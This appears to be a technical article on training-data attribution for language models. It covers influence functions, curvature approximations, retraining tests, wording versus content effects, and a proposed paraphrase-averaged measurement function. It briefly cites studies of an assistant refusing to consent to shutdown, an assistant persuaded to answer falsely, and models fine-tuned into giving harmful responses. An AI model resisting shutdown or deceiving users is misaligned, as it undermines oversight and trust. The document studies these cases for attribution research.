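# Paraphrase-averaged measurement functions for tracing generated text to training data

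## What training-data attribution measures

Training-data attribution estimates how a machine-learning model's behaviour would change if its developers added, removed or reweighted particular training documents. For a language model, an investigator usually starts with a prompt and the completion the model generated from it, then scores training documents by how much each one made that completion more likely. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) took a dialogue in which an AI assistant refused to consent to a shutdown and searched pretraining data for the passages that most raised the probability of the refusal. Such passages help to show whether a model is splicing together old text or generalising from something broader.

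Most training-data attribution work scores documents against the exact wording of the completion, and the scores tend to reflect that wording as well as the content. One possible remedy is to average over many rewordings of the completion. No published study appears to have computed influence on such an average and then tested the result by retraining a model, so the case for averaging rests on mathematics and on experiments with related methods. The mathematics is the same for the exact wording and the average, and it starts from the probability a model assigns to a text.

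### Log-probability and its gradient

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole completion is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Taking the natural logarithm turns the product into a sum:

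log p(c | x; θ) = Σₜ log p(cₜ | x, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁; θ)

Here x is the prompt, c₁, c₂ and so on are the tokens of the completion c, and θ is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Suppose the prompt is "The first President of the United States was", each word is one token, and the model gives probability 0.5 to "George" and then 0.9 to "Washington". The completion has probability 0.45 and log-probability −0.69 − 0.11, or about −0.80. This sum excludes any probability the model gives to other ways of naming the same man.

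The gradient of the log-probability, written ∇ log p, lists the rate at which the log-probability changes as each weight increases. Training on a document moves the weights roughly along the gradient of that document's log-probability. If the gradients of a document and a completion point in similar directions, training on the document also makes the completion more likely.

The tokens in a completion do not contribute equally to its gradient. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, show that the gradient of log p for a single token equals (1 − p) times the gradient of its log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. A token at probability 0.99 therefore keeps only a hundredth of its log-odds gradient, and tokens that were hard for the model to predict tend to dominate. A token can be hard to predict because it carries a fact or merely because it belongs to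 an unusual turn of phrase.

### The counterfactual and the measurement function

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a short companion to the work of Grosse and colleagues, frames attribution as a counterfactual question: how would the trained weights, and therefore the outputs, change if someone added a copy of a given document to the training set? Other researchers ask about removing the document instead. For small changes, the two effects are equal in size and opposite in sign.

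In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) divide machine learning into three steps: choose the training data, run a learning algorithm on it, and evaluate the resulting model. They call the last step the measurement function, which takes the model's weights θ and returns a single number, f(θ). Attribution predicts how that number would change if the training data changed. For generated text, Grosse and colleagues set f(θ) = log p(c | x; θ), the exact-string target.

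For a fixed f, the influence of a document z is the value of f after training on the full dataset minus its value after training without z. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) gives this definition for the classical version of the problem. Computing influence directly requires a new training run for every document, which is infeasible for a large model.

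### The influence formula

Influence functions, a technique from the robust statistics of the 1970s, avoid the retraining by asking about a very small change. Give document z a little extra weight ε in the training objective. If training has reached a minimum, the gradient of the objective is zero there, and it must be zero again at the new minimum for each small value of ε. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε shows how fast the weights move. Multiplying by the gradient of f then shows how fast f moves:

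I_f(z) = ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ log p(z; θ)

The influence score is the gradient of the measurement, times the inverse of the Hessian H, times the gradient of the training document's log-likelihood. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it describes how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in each direction. Its inverse shrinks weight changes in directions where the loss rises sharply and enlarges them where it rises slowly. Without H, the score is the dot product of the two gradients.

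A positive score means that the document raises f, so with the exact-string target it makes the completion more likely. Grosse and colleagues follow the same convention. Their formula has a minus sign because it uses the document's loss, which is minus its log-likelihood. Other papers use different sign conventions. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that their sign is the opposite of that in the original deep-learning formulation, because they estimate the effect of leaving a document out and the original reports the effect of upweighting it. The sign also flips if f is a loss instead of a log-probability.

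If a score includes the weight of a single added copy, which is 1/N for a training set of N documents, a score of 0.1 means that one more copy of the document raises the log-probability of the whole completion by 0.1. This multiplies the completion's probability by e^0.1, or about 1.105. In the invented example above, the log-probability rises from −0.80 to −0.70 and the probability from 0.45 to just under 0.50. For a fifty-token completion, the same score is an average rise of 0.002 in log-probability per token.

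When Grosse and colleagues examined eight completions on a 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare and no document reached 1. Since a typical completion has a log-probability far below −1, they concluded that the model had learned these responses from many documents, not just one or a few.

### Approximating the curvature

The Hessian has one row and one column for every weight. With 52 billion weights, it has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, which makes it far too large to store, let alone invert. The inverse also may not exist, or may not mean what the derivation assumes, because developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum and large networks have directions in which the loss is flat or curves downward.

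Practitioners first replace H with G + λI, where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the weights, and λ is a small damping constant that guarantees an inverse. They then approximate G itself. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's share of the matrix from two much smaller ones, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC then re-estimates the curvature along each direction that those two matrices define. Practitioners fit this approximation once per model. For each new f, they compute one vector, the gradient of f multiplied by the inverse. A document's score is the dot product of that vector with the document's gradient.

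It is unsettled how much the quality of the approximation matters. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) found that more faithful curvature consistently gave better scores in small classifiers trained on about 1,600 images of handwritten digits. They traced most of the error to the mis-scaling that EK-FAC's last step corrects. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from the same correction in GPT-2-type language models. On an 810-million-parameter language model, however, Grosse and colleagues found that the plain dot product, which omits curvature altogether, was clearly less accurate than EK-FAC. They measured accuracy against a reference quantity other than retraining.

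### A local change, and retraining as the test

That reference quantity comes from *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* by Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022). Earlier researchers had found that influence scores in neural networks predict the effect of retraining badly. Bae and colleagues traced the mismatch to five sources. Two are approximation errors, from treating the response as linear and from solving the matrix equation inexactly. The other three, which accounted for most of the mismatch, arise because influence functions measure something other than the effect of retraining. Influence functions start from the final weights rather than a fresh initialisation, the damping keeps the new weights close to the old ones, and the calculation leaves out the progress an unfinished model would make by training longer.

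What the scores do approximate is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ D(h(θ, xᵢ), h(θˢ, xᵢ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on its training data, where h denotes the network's outputs, θˢ the final weights and D a measure of disagreement between outputs. The second term is the loss on document z, and the third penalises movement of the weights. The score therefore describes how the finished model would change to fit z slightly better while otherwise staying much the same. *Steering by Influence* (2026) states more strictly that the damped Gauss–Newton formula gives the exact influence for this modified problem but only an approximation for the original one.

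Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with three kinds of recomputed result for image classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The figures are Pearson correlations between the estimated and recomputed changes in test loss after removing one training example.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the final weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
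| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

In their one language experiment, on a two-layer transformer, the same three differences outweighed the two errors. Grosse and colleagues therefore validated their scores against the PBRF instead of retraining. They left open how well the PBRF captures the training effects that people care about.

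Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer a more charitable explanation for the low correlations, which is that the result of a single retraining run is mostly noise. Two training runs on identical data give different models because the initial weights and the order of the data are random, and removing one example from a large dataset changes the results much less than this randomness does. They consider leave-one-out retraining a sound target, but one that takes many runs to measure. They also prove that influence functions emerge as the limit of a method that differentiates through the whole training run, under assumptions about the training procedure that do not include a convex loss.

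Retraining is still the reference test because it measures what people want to know. Removing many documents at once is one way to produce an effect larger than the noise. For the linear datamodeling score, which Ilyas and Engstrom use, the tester drops random subsets of the training data, retrains on what is left each time, and checks whether the attribution method ranks the resulting values of f correctly. For a two-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on instructions, with 1 per cent of the data removed, EK-FAC did no better than guessing, while Ilyas and Engstrom's method, which differentiates exactly through the training run, reached a rank correlation of 0.97. That figure is for a fixed random seed, and accuracy falls as more data is removed. The method also takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, for each f.

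Experiments that remove chosen documents give more favourable results. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that showed a given grammatical construction or stated a given fact, retrained, and compared the models to confirm that the original had learned the property from those sentences. They then tested whether influence scores on the full model identified the removed sentences. On average the top-scoring sentences were relevant, though they did not always contain the property. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), reviewing recent work on language models, reports that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting data. A score of 0.1 is therefore best taken as a prediction about behaviour near the final weights and a hypothesis about the effect of retraining.

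### The choice of f

In the formula, f can be any number that varies smoothly with the weights, not just the log-probability of one string. If a new f has a gradient in the same direction as the old one, every score changes by the same factor and the ranking of documents stays the same. The log-probability and log-odds of a one-token answer have gradients in the same direction, by Yu and colleagues' identity. When Yu and colleagues switched to log-odds, one true source document moved from rank 582 of 1,000 to first place. Because their answers were one token long, the reordering must have come from the training documents' side of the formula.

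Changing f can change which documents rank highest if the new gradient points in a different direction. Sindlinger and colleagues score each document on a correct sentence and on a minimally different incorrect one, then subtract. Apart from a normalisation step, this gives the document's influence on the difference between the two log-probabilities, in which much of what the sentences share cancels. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replace the output string with a measure of how strongly the model's internal activity points along a direction that represents a trait such as "evil". When they filtered fine-tuning data by the resulting scores and retrained models of seven and eight billion parameters, the results matched or beat those from ordinary influence functions.

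The investigator chooses the measurement function before computing any score. Scores for the exact string measure how much each document raised the probability of one particular sequence of tokens, while scores for a mean over rewordings measure how much it raised the average log-probability of a set of texts. A document can rank high on one measure and low on the other.

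## How far attribution follows wording

A training document can raise the probability of a completion by making every paraphrase of it more likely, or by making its particular wording more likely. Content influence is the part of an influence score that is common to all texts with the same meaning, and wording influence is the part that depends on the completion's phrasing.

Reading the top-ranked documents does not show whether they ranked highly for their wording or their content. A document that explains the consumer price index will contain the words "consumer price index", so it can share words or word sequences with the completion (lexical overlap) in either case. Telling the two cases apart takes an experiment that changes the wording and keeps the content the same, or the reverse.

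A document that repeats an unusual phrase can make a completion containing that phrase more likely, so its high score is not a calculation error. But it would be a mistake to treat that score as evidence of where the model learned the completion's ideas.

### Model size and layers

The first evidence from large models came in 2023, when Grosse and colleagues compared models ranging from 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In a dialogue they labelled "trade", a user proposed a deal between two modules of an AI assistant. The helpfulness module could give a slightly harmful answer now if the harmlessness module could give a slightly unhelpful one later. The assistant refused and warned of "a race to the bottom". For the 810-million-parameter model, the top-ranked training document was a comment about parody and misinformation that had only that phrase in common with the dialogue. For the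 52-billion-parameter model, it was an article about designing an AI agent's objectives so that the agent does no damage while it explores.

Other completions showed the same contrast. In one, a user persuaded the assistant to answer falsely, and it wrote a comic account of Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister. The small model's top 50 passages all contained keywords from the dialogue, such as "Nickelback", while the large model's top 50 were political satire, fake news and parody. Keyword matches could also score highly on the small model, where a passage about Nickelback's Grammy nomination scored 2.57, enough to multiply the predicted probability of the whole completion by about 13.

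Simple facts were an exception. At every model size, the top 100 passages for the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" and the completion "the Consumer Price Index" often contained the necessary fact, and the top 100 passages for famous quotations all contained near-identical text. In both cases, passages that match the wording also match the content.

These comparisons rest on selected examples. Grosse and colleagues also excluded passages whose influence was concentrated almost entirely in a few tokens, because such passages often looked irrelevant. They did not settle whether the cause was algorithmic error or real influence. A match on a single phrase could produce that pattern, so the remaining lists may understate how far the scores follow wording.

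The layers of the network also differ in how closely their matches follow wording. A score is a sum over layers, so Grosse and colleagues could recompute the 52-billion-parameter model's rankings from the lower, middle or upper third alone. For the inflation prompt, the top passages from the lower and upper thirds both contained "Consumer Price Index". The top passage from the middle third discussed consumer confidence, trade deficits and personal spending, but did not mention the index. The middle layers tended to give more thematic matches across prompts.

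That does not mean that keeping only the middle layers would isolate content influence. Their top passage on inflation lacks the one fact in the completion. Across 50 prompts, influence was also spread almost evenly over the lower, middle and upper layers, so keeping only the middle third would discard most of the total, probably including some content influence.

### Rewording and reordering an invented fact

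Grosse and colleagues also tested wording directly. They took the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the completion "Zorald Pfaff", an invented fact that the model could not already know, and computed how much various made-up training sentences would influence that completion. Sentences that reworded the fact remained influential as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came after the rest of the fact. Changing the meaning reduced the influence, and deleting the name brought it close to zero. A second invented fact, that a substance called Gleem consists of hydrogenium and oxium, gave the same pattern.

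Reversing the order had a much larger effect than rewording. When the name came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", most of the influence disappeared. The remainder did not change when the researchers deleted the words about the presidency, so it came from the name, not the fact. Order also mattered in translation. For a prompt that called for translating English into Mandarin, swapping the English and Mandarin lines of one training passage cut its score from 0.116 to 0.030. A passage with only the Mandarin scored 0.020.

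Grosse and colleagues suggest this happens because a model starts building its representation of the words in its input in the lower layers, but forms detailed predictions in the upper layers. On this account, training on a sentence that begins with the name changes how the model represents the name more than how it predicts it. They caution that full training might still transfer a fact from one word order to the other, which a local estimate would miss.

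These tests varied the training document, whereas averaging over rewordings varies the completion. The influence formula is almost symmetric between the two, except that the prompt's tokens do not count toward f, so the results partly apply to averaging. They suggest that the score for a fact persists when the surrounding words change. However, the completion in the Astrobia test was a name, which has no real rewordings. Averaging over completions would also keep the prompt first, so it could not restore credit to documents that state the fact in the opposite order.

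### Answer format in fine-tuning data

Researchers who say that attribution follows "form" sometimes mean the format of an answer, not its phrasing. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) wrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats each, producing 35 datasets in which task and format vary independently. The benchmarks cover trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and predicting the output of code. The formats fall into three classes: binary judgements (True/False or Yes/No), choices among four labelled options (A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4), and answers in JSON, a structured data notation.

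For 64 examples from each dataset, Kim and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss on the answer alone. They then averaged the cosine similarity, a measure of whether two gradients point the same way, over all pairs of examples from two datasets. Variation among the gradients within each dataset pulls this average toward zero, so they corrected for it:

alignment(A, B) = c(A, B) / √(c(A, A) · c(B, B))

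Here c(A, B) is the average cosine between datasets A and B, and c(A, A) is the average between different examples within A. Alignment was near 0.4 for different tasks in the same format class. It was near 0 for the same task in different classes, about the same as for pairs of datasets that shared neither. The pattern held in eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from early pretraining checkpoints through later fine-tuning.

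This is strong evidence about gradient similarity without the curvature term, but much weaker evidence about phrasing. An answer of "B" aligned with an answer of "2", although the two share no words, and Kim and colleagues left out the weights that convert tokens to and from vectors so that shared vocabulary could not produce the alignment. "B" and "True" are also not rewordings of each other. Each gets its meaning from the question, and a model that learns to answer "B" learns a different kind of response from one that learns to answer "True".

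Kim and colleagues then examined LESS, a method that chooses fine-tuning data by gradient similarity to a target benchmark. Its developers had released the 5 per cent of a 270,000-example pool that it selected for each of three targets. Each selection contained more than its share of the target's own format:

- 3.7 times the pool's share of letter answers for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge
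- 2.4 times the share of step-by-step reasoning for BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks
- 1.9 times the share of short answers for TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test

The first figure reflects a small share of the data, since letter answers made up 0.9 per cent of the pool and so come to only about 3 per cent of the selection for MMLU. The second depends on how one labels the reasoning examples, and falls to 1.7 under a broader definition. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that data in the target's format often improves benchmark scores, but they dispute the claim that LESS works by finding examples of the right skill.

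### Repeated facts and decoys

Yu and colleagues tested attribution on facts that a model could have learned from only one set of documents. For their Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), from October 2026, they fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on documents about invented functions, each of which always returns the same invented value. An AI model wrote the documents in seven genres, from tutorials to test suites. The test prompts used the template "The output of … is", which appeared in none of these documents. For a second task, they trained a model on invented rules for sending objects to one of two queues, then tested it with new nouns, new combinations of properties and new phrasing.

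The researchers then varied the dataset one property at a time. One was redundancy, the number N of differently worded documents that state each fact, which ranged from 1 to 50. Another was the presence of lexical distractors, one-line decoys that copy the test template but describe a different function. For each fact, the researchers measured recall, the fraction of its N documents that a method ranks in its top N. A random ranking would have a recall of about 0.02, or 0.01 with decoys.

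The table shows recall on the function task with 50 facts. TRAK compresses gradients with a random projection and then applies its own curvature correction. BM25 is a search-engine formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. It does not use the model.

| Method | N = 1 | N = 50 | N = 1, with decoys | N = 50, with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
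| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Averaged over all values of N, recall with decoys was 0.06 for EK-FAC and 0.96 for BM25.

The fall as redundancy increases has several possible causes besides the variety of wordings. Without decoys, training ran for about 1,000 steps regardless of the number of documents, so it used each document 200 times at N = 1 and four times at N = 50. Compression also matters. A version of TRAK with a projection about 32 times as wide fell from 0.97 to 0.51.

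The decoys differ from the other documents in length as well as phrasing. A decoy has about 12 tokens and a fact document about 250. The standard score averages over a document's tokens, which favours short documents. When Yu and colleagues kept only each document's highest-scoring tokens, EK-FAC's average recall with decoys rose from 0.06 to 0.87, with no change to the loss or the curvature. Other gradient methods stayed at 0.22 or below until they also replaced the loss with log-odds. Much of the low recall with decoys therefore came from how the methods combined token scores.

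Some decoys may also help cause the answer. Each decoy ends in the same answer token as the fact it accompanies, so training on it plausibly makes that token more likely after the test template. The benchmark counts decoys as irrelevant because they do not state the fact. This is a reasonable way to define relevant content, but it does not measure how decoys affect the model.

BM25 does well because every invented function has a unique name, which appears in both the test prompt and the source documents. On the queue task, where the prompt and sources share distinctive property words, BM25 had perfect recall, while EK-FAC, the best gradient method, averaged 0.19. Shared words identify the right content in both tasks, so the benchmark does not test what happens when a document shares a completion's content but not its vocabulary. Gradient methods can still work when the template changes. With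 one document per fact and no decoys, TRAK and EK-FAC found most of the source documents, even though none of those documents used the test phrasing.

On a separate fact-tracing benchmark, FTRACE-TREX, Yu and colleagues removed each method's top-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how much its factual accuracy fell. With the standard loss and the largest number of removals, the drop was 30 per cent for EK-FAC, 8 per cent for TRAK and 7 per cent for the plain gradient dot product. The model therefore depended on many of EK-FAC's top documents. The test did not vary phrasing, so it cannot show whether the model depended on their wording or their content.

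### Sentences whose effect retraining confirmed

Sindlinger and colleagues' retraining experiments covered grammatical properties including the use of negative polarity items, which are words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation. In the largest run, on 5.6 billion tokens, removing sentences with these items cut accuracy on the matching test from 86 to 54 per cent. Guessing gives 50 per cent.

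Facts were harder to isolate, because removing the supporting sentences from Wikipedia lowered accuracy only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent on facts with reasonable evidence in the corpus. The attribution test therefore used the facts that the full model answered correctly and the reduced model did not. There were 261 of these for Wikipedia.

Sindlinger and colleagues then ranked training sentences by their correct-minus-incorrect score and counted how many of the top ten had the property in question. These are the best results that any of three influence methods achieved:

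| Property | Share of top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier ("There are few cars") | 86% |
| Negative polarity items and question word order | up to 51% |
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

BM25 found reflexives perfectly and tied with the best influence method on question word order. It did worse on everything else, so influence scores contained information that simple word matching missed.

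Still, the matches often shared a specific word with the test sentence. Among retrieved sentences that contained a negative polarity item, only about 30 per cent contained a different item from the test sentence. That share was 11 per cent for "there" with a quantifier and below 3 per cent for the other two constructions. This suggests that wording influenced the matches, although the shares would also be low if a few common words accounted for most examples in the training data. Rewording is a doubtful remedy in any case, because it can remove the grammatical feature under study. "I've stopped playing" means much the same as "I'm not playing anymore", but it lacks the negative polarity item "anymore".

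Sindlinger and colleagues sorted the ten top-ranked Wikipedia sentences for each fact by what they mentioned. Of those K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, retrieved, 66 per cent named only one of the two entities in the fact, such as Paris but not France, and 19 per cent named both. About 22 per cent were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these fragments to a normalisation step that raises the weight of a single mention in a short text.

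A mention of Paris alone is lexical overlap, but averaging over rewordings would do little to remove its influence, because nearly every rewording of a statement about Paris contains the name. The mention may also be a cause of the answer, since frequent mentions can make a model more likely to answer "Paris". Averaging should have more effect on sentences that match only the wording of the relation, such as "capital of". Sentences that used such wording with a different answer made up 4 to 9 per cent of the top-ranked sentences, and sentences that named neither entity made up 2 to 13 per cent.

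These results come from small models, one random seed per training run, and a sample of five million training sentences. The researchers expect matches to be more abstract in larger models, in line with earlier results from Grosse and colleagues.

### Agreement between attribution methods

If gradient methods only matched words, their rankings should resemble BM25's. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) compared twelve methods on seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activity, text embeddings from separate models, or lexical overlap. Each model was fine-tuned on five datasets, and the comparison used 1,000 random documents from each dataset.

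Agreement between gradient and lexical methods was low. One test measured how often one method's scores correctly predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher, where chance is 50 per cent. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only for methods of the same type. Across types, only pairings of lexical with embedding methods exceeded 65 per cent.

Schoenegger and Roth also read the nearest neighbours of selected documents under four methods. Neighbours found by gradient often shared a structure or a type of response but few keywords. For example, refusals of unsafe requests were neighbours of statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date. BM25 often matched documents on repeated prompt templates.

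These results count against the idea that gradient methods are a compute-intensive form of word matching. They fit the finding of Kim and colleagues that gradients reflect the kind of answer. They do not settle how much wording affects the very top of a ranking, because 1,000 random documents will seldom include the close verbal matches that a search of the whole training set finds. Schoenegger and Roth did no retraining, so low agreement does not show which method is right.

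An earlier comparison was less favourable to gradients. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models on 20 harmful examples and 230 benign ones, and looked for the source of the models' harmful responses. The harmful examples were clearly responsible as a group. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 gave harmful responses to 0.24 per cent of test requests. Fine-tuning on benign examples alone raised that to 0.48 per cent, while fine-tuning on the mixture raised it to 90 per cent.

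On Llama 2, three gradient-based methods ranked a harmful example first in at most 7.3 per cent of cases, while a method that compares the model's internal activity did so in 97.7 per cent. In one case, two of the gradient methods traced instructions for insider trading to an explanation of linear regression.

The second method may have succeeded partly because of wording. In the same case, it matched the request to a training example about identity theft that also began "Give step-by-step instructions". When Yu and colleagues tested a similar method on prompts in a format that the source documents never used, its average recall on the function task was 0.10.

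### Which results concern phrasing

The studies differ in the size of the models, in the training data they score and in what they vary.

| Study | Parameters | Training data | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 810 million to 52 billion | Pretraining passages | Model size, layers, wording and order of invented facts |
| Li and colleagues | 7 billion | Fine-tuning examples | Type and proportion of examples |
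| Kim and colleagues | 1 to 13 billion | Fine-tuning examples | Task and answer format |
| Yu and colleagues | 4 billion | Fine-tuning documents | Redundancy and decoys |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | GPT-2 small and medium | Pretraining sentences | Presence of a construction or fact |
| Schoenegger and Roth | 0.6 to 8 billion | Fine-tuning examples | Attribution method |

Grosse and colleagues found more abstract matches in larger models, while Kim and colleagues found that format dominates at every size. These results seem to conflict mostly because the two studies examined different things. Grosse and colleagues traced long completions to pretraining passages. Kim and colleagues compared the gradients of answers as short as one letter, and they say that the earlier work concerns something else. Both findings could be true of the same model. It is also unknown whether the trend toward abstraction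 continues in larger models, since the largest model Grosse and colleagues studied had 52 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2023.

Rewording can vary only phrasing, and few of these results isolate the effect of phrasing. Grosse and colleagues' tests with invented facts isolate it most cleanly and show little sensitivity to phrasing once the order is right, but they cover only two facts, with completions of a few words. The "race to the bottom" passage and others like it suggest that phrasing does matter, but they are selected examples from a small model. The word-specific matches in Sindlinger and colleagues' data are only suggestive, and hard to interpret, because nobody changed the wording of the test sentence while keeping its meaning.

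The two sets of findings from Grosse and colleagues may be compatible. A long completion contains many optional turns of phrase, while a name contains none, and the phrases that the model found hard to predict contribute most to a completion's gradient. If this explanation is right, averaging over rewordings would remove the effect of wording most from long, free-form completions and least from short factual ones. No study in the table tests this.

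Answer format needs separate treatment because it can be part of the behaviour an investigator wants to explain. If a model replies with a single letter because its fine-tuning examples did, those examples are a cause of the reply and should score highly. Rewordings that all keep the single letter would preserve the examples' influence, while replacing it with full sentences would lower their scores and also change the behaviour being attributed.

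## Definition of the paraphrase-averaged target

The paraphrase-averaged target is the mean log-probability of several wordings of a completion. Suppose a model answers a prompt x with a completion c, and an investigator collects K texts, y₁ to y_K, that express the content of c in other words or other languages. The measurement function is then:

f_K(θ) = (1/K) Σₖ log p(yₖ | x; θ)

The K texts form the paraphrase set. They come from a paraphraser, which may be a person, a model or a fixed procedure. Mathematically, the paraphraser is a probability distribution q over texts. If it draws each text independently, the average approaches an expectation as K grows:

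f_q(θ) = E_{y∼q}[log p(y | x; θ)] = Σ_y q(y) log p(y | x; θ)

The last sum is over all possible texts, each weighted by the probability that the paraphraser produces it. Two paraphrasers that produce the same texts with different probabilities therefore define different targets, even if both always preserve the meaning.

In both formulas, only p depends on the model's weights. The prompt and the rewordings stay fixed. If the model under study writes its own rewordings, the investigator must still treat them as fixed text. Otherwise the target would also reflect changes in how the model paraphrases.

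The gradient of a mean is the mean of the gradients, so a document's score for the paraphrase-averaged target equals the mean of its exact-string scores for the K rewordings. A score of 0.1 corresponds to a rise of about 10.5 per cent in the geometric mean of the rewordings' probabilities, rather than in the probability of a single text.

### The counterfactual question

A document's score for this target estimates how much the average log-probability of the rewordings would fall if the model were trained without that document. The definition of influence that Mlodozeniec and colleagues give applies to any measurement function, so one could in principle check the score by retraining the model without the document, measuring the log-probability of every rewording under both models, and averaging the differences.

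An average can hide how a document's influence varies from one wording to the next. Take two documents with these invented scores:

| | Original wording | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Mean of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Document B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the exact-string target, A scores three times as high as B. With the average over all three wordings, they tie, although only B supports the content however the model phrases it. Telling such documents apart requires the separate scores as well as the mean. Some of those scores may be negative, because the probabilities of all possible completions sum to one, and a document that raises the probability of one phrasing can lower that of others.

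### Existing work on related targets

As of December 2026, no paper or post appears to have proposed this average as a target for training-data attribution or computed influence on it. Researchers have used most of its components separately.

The same algebra appears in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025). The researchers wanted to know which fine-tuning examples improve a model's accuracy, but accuracy has no useful gradient. They used the mean log-likelihood of a set of correct answers instead:

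f(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

Each answer in this formula belongs to a different problem. If every xᵢ were the same prompt and every yᵢ a rewording of the same answer, the formula would be the paraphrase-averaged target. Averaging over many problems favours documents that help with mathematics or code in general, while averaging over rewordings should favour documents that support one particular statement.

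The closest work on wording is *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* by Gu, Pang and Shen (2026). They study how to choose fine-tuning data for a target task when small changes to the task's examples alter the choice. For each example, they write several variants with minor differences in wording or formatting and compute each variant's gradient, adjusted by the optimiser's state. At every layer, they measure the gradients' size and their spread around the mean. They pick a layer where the gradients are large but stable, rank the training data by gradient similarity at that layer, and combine this ranking with one from a text-embedding model.

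The mean vector in this procedure is close to the gradient of a paraphrase-averaged target, but Gu and colleagues use it to measure spread and balance the two rankings, not to score training examples. They also reword the prompt more than the answer. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a scene, they change only the wording of the instructions.

Their results show that the wording of a target can matter a great deal. For each of five variants, they selected the top 5 per cent of the training pool. They then measured the overlap between selections by dividing the number of examples in both by the number in either. Random selections would overlap by about 2.6 per cent.

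| Method | Llama 2 7B, HellaSwag | Qwen3 4B, HellaSwag | Llama 2 7B, five tasks | Qwen3 4B, five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | 23% | 18% | 48% | 40% |
| Gu and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 58% | 49% |

An overlap of 23 per cent means that two selections share only about 37 per cent of their examples. The new method was more stable on average, but on TyDiQA with Qwen3 its overlap was 50 per cent, compared with 63 for LESS. Most of the average improvement came from using a single layer. This layer was always in the middle of the network, where Grosse and colleagues had found the more thematic matches. Stability alone does not show that a selection is right, but models retrained on these selections scored 2.1 and 1.0 percentage points above random selection on average.

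Other researchers have used rewordings without averaging them into a target. *Select or Project?* (2026) paraphrased every example in a fine-tuning set and, using each paraphrase as a separate query, tested whether its gradient was closest to that of its original. Sindlinger and colleagues expressed each fact in three ways, such as "X was born in Y" and "The birthplace of X is Y", and counted the fact as learned only if the model preferred the right answer under all three. They used that rule to decide which facts to study, not as a measurement function.

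### Which wordings to include and how to weight them

The paraphrase set can include or exclude the original completion. The reason to include it is that the model produced it and it certainly has the right meaning, but including it brings back part of the exact-string score. With nine rewordings and equal weights, the original has a weight of one tenth, so a document that scores 1 for the original and 0 for the rest still scores 0.1. Grosse and colleagues rarely saw scores above 0.1 on their largest model, so this could be enough to keep a document that matches only the wording near the top of a ranking.

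Leaving the original out removes this remainder. It also allows a comparison between the original and the rewordings. If a document scores much higher for the original, the difference is probably due to phrasing or to some detail that the rewordings lost.

Investigators can also give the rewordings unequal weights:

f_w(θ) = Σₖ wₖ log p(yₖ | x; θ), where the weights wₖ sum to 1

An equally weighted average estimates f_q if the rewordings are independent draws from q and repeats are kept. Deleting duplicates changes the target because it removes the extra weight that q gives to common wordings. Equal weights can also favour whichever kind of text is most common in the set. With eight English rewordings and two French translations, English has 80 per cent of the weight. An investigator who wants the languages to count equally would give each English text a weight of 1/16 and each French text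 1/4.

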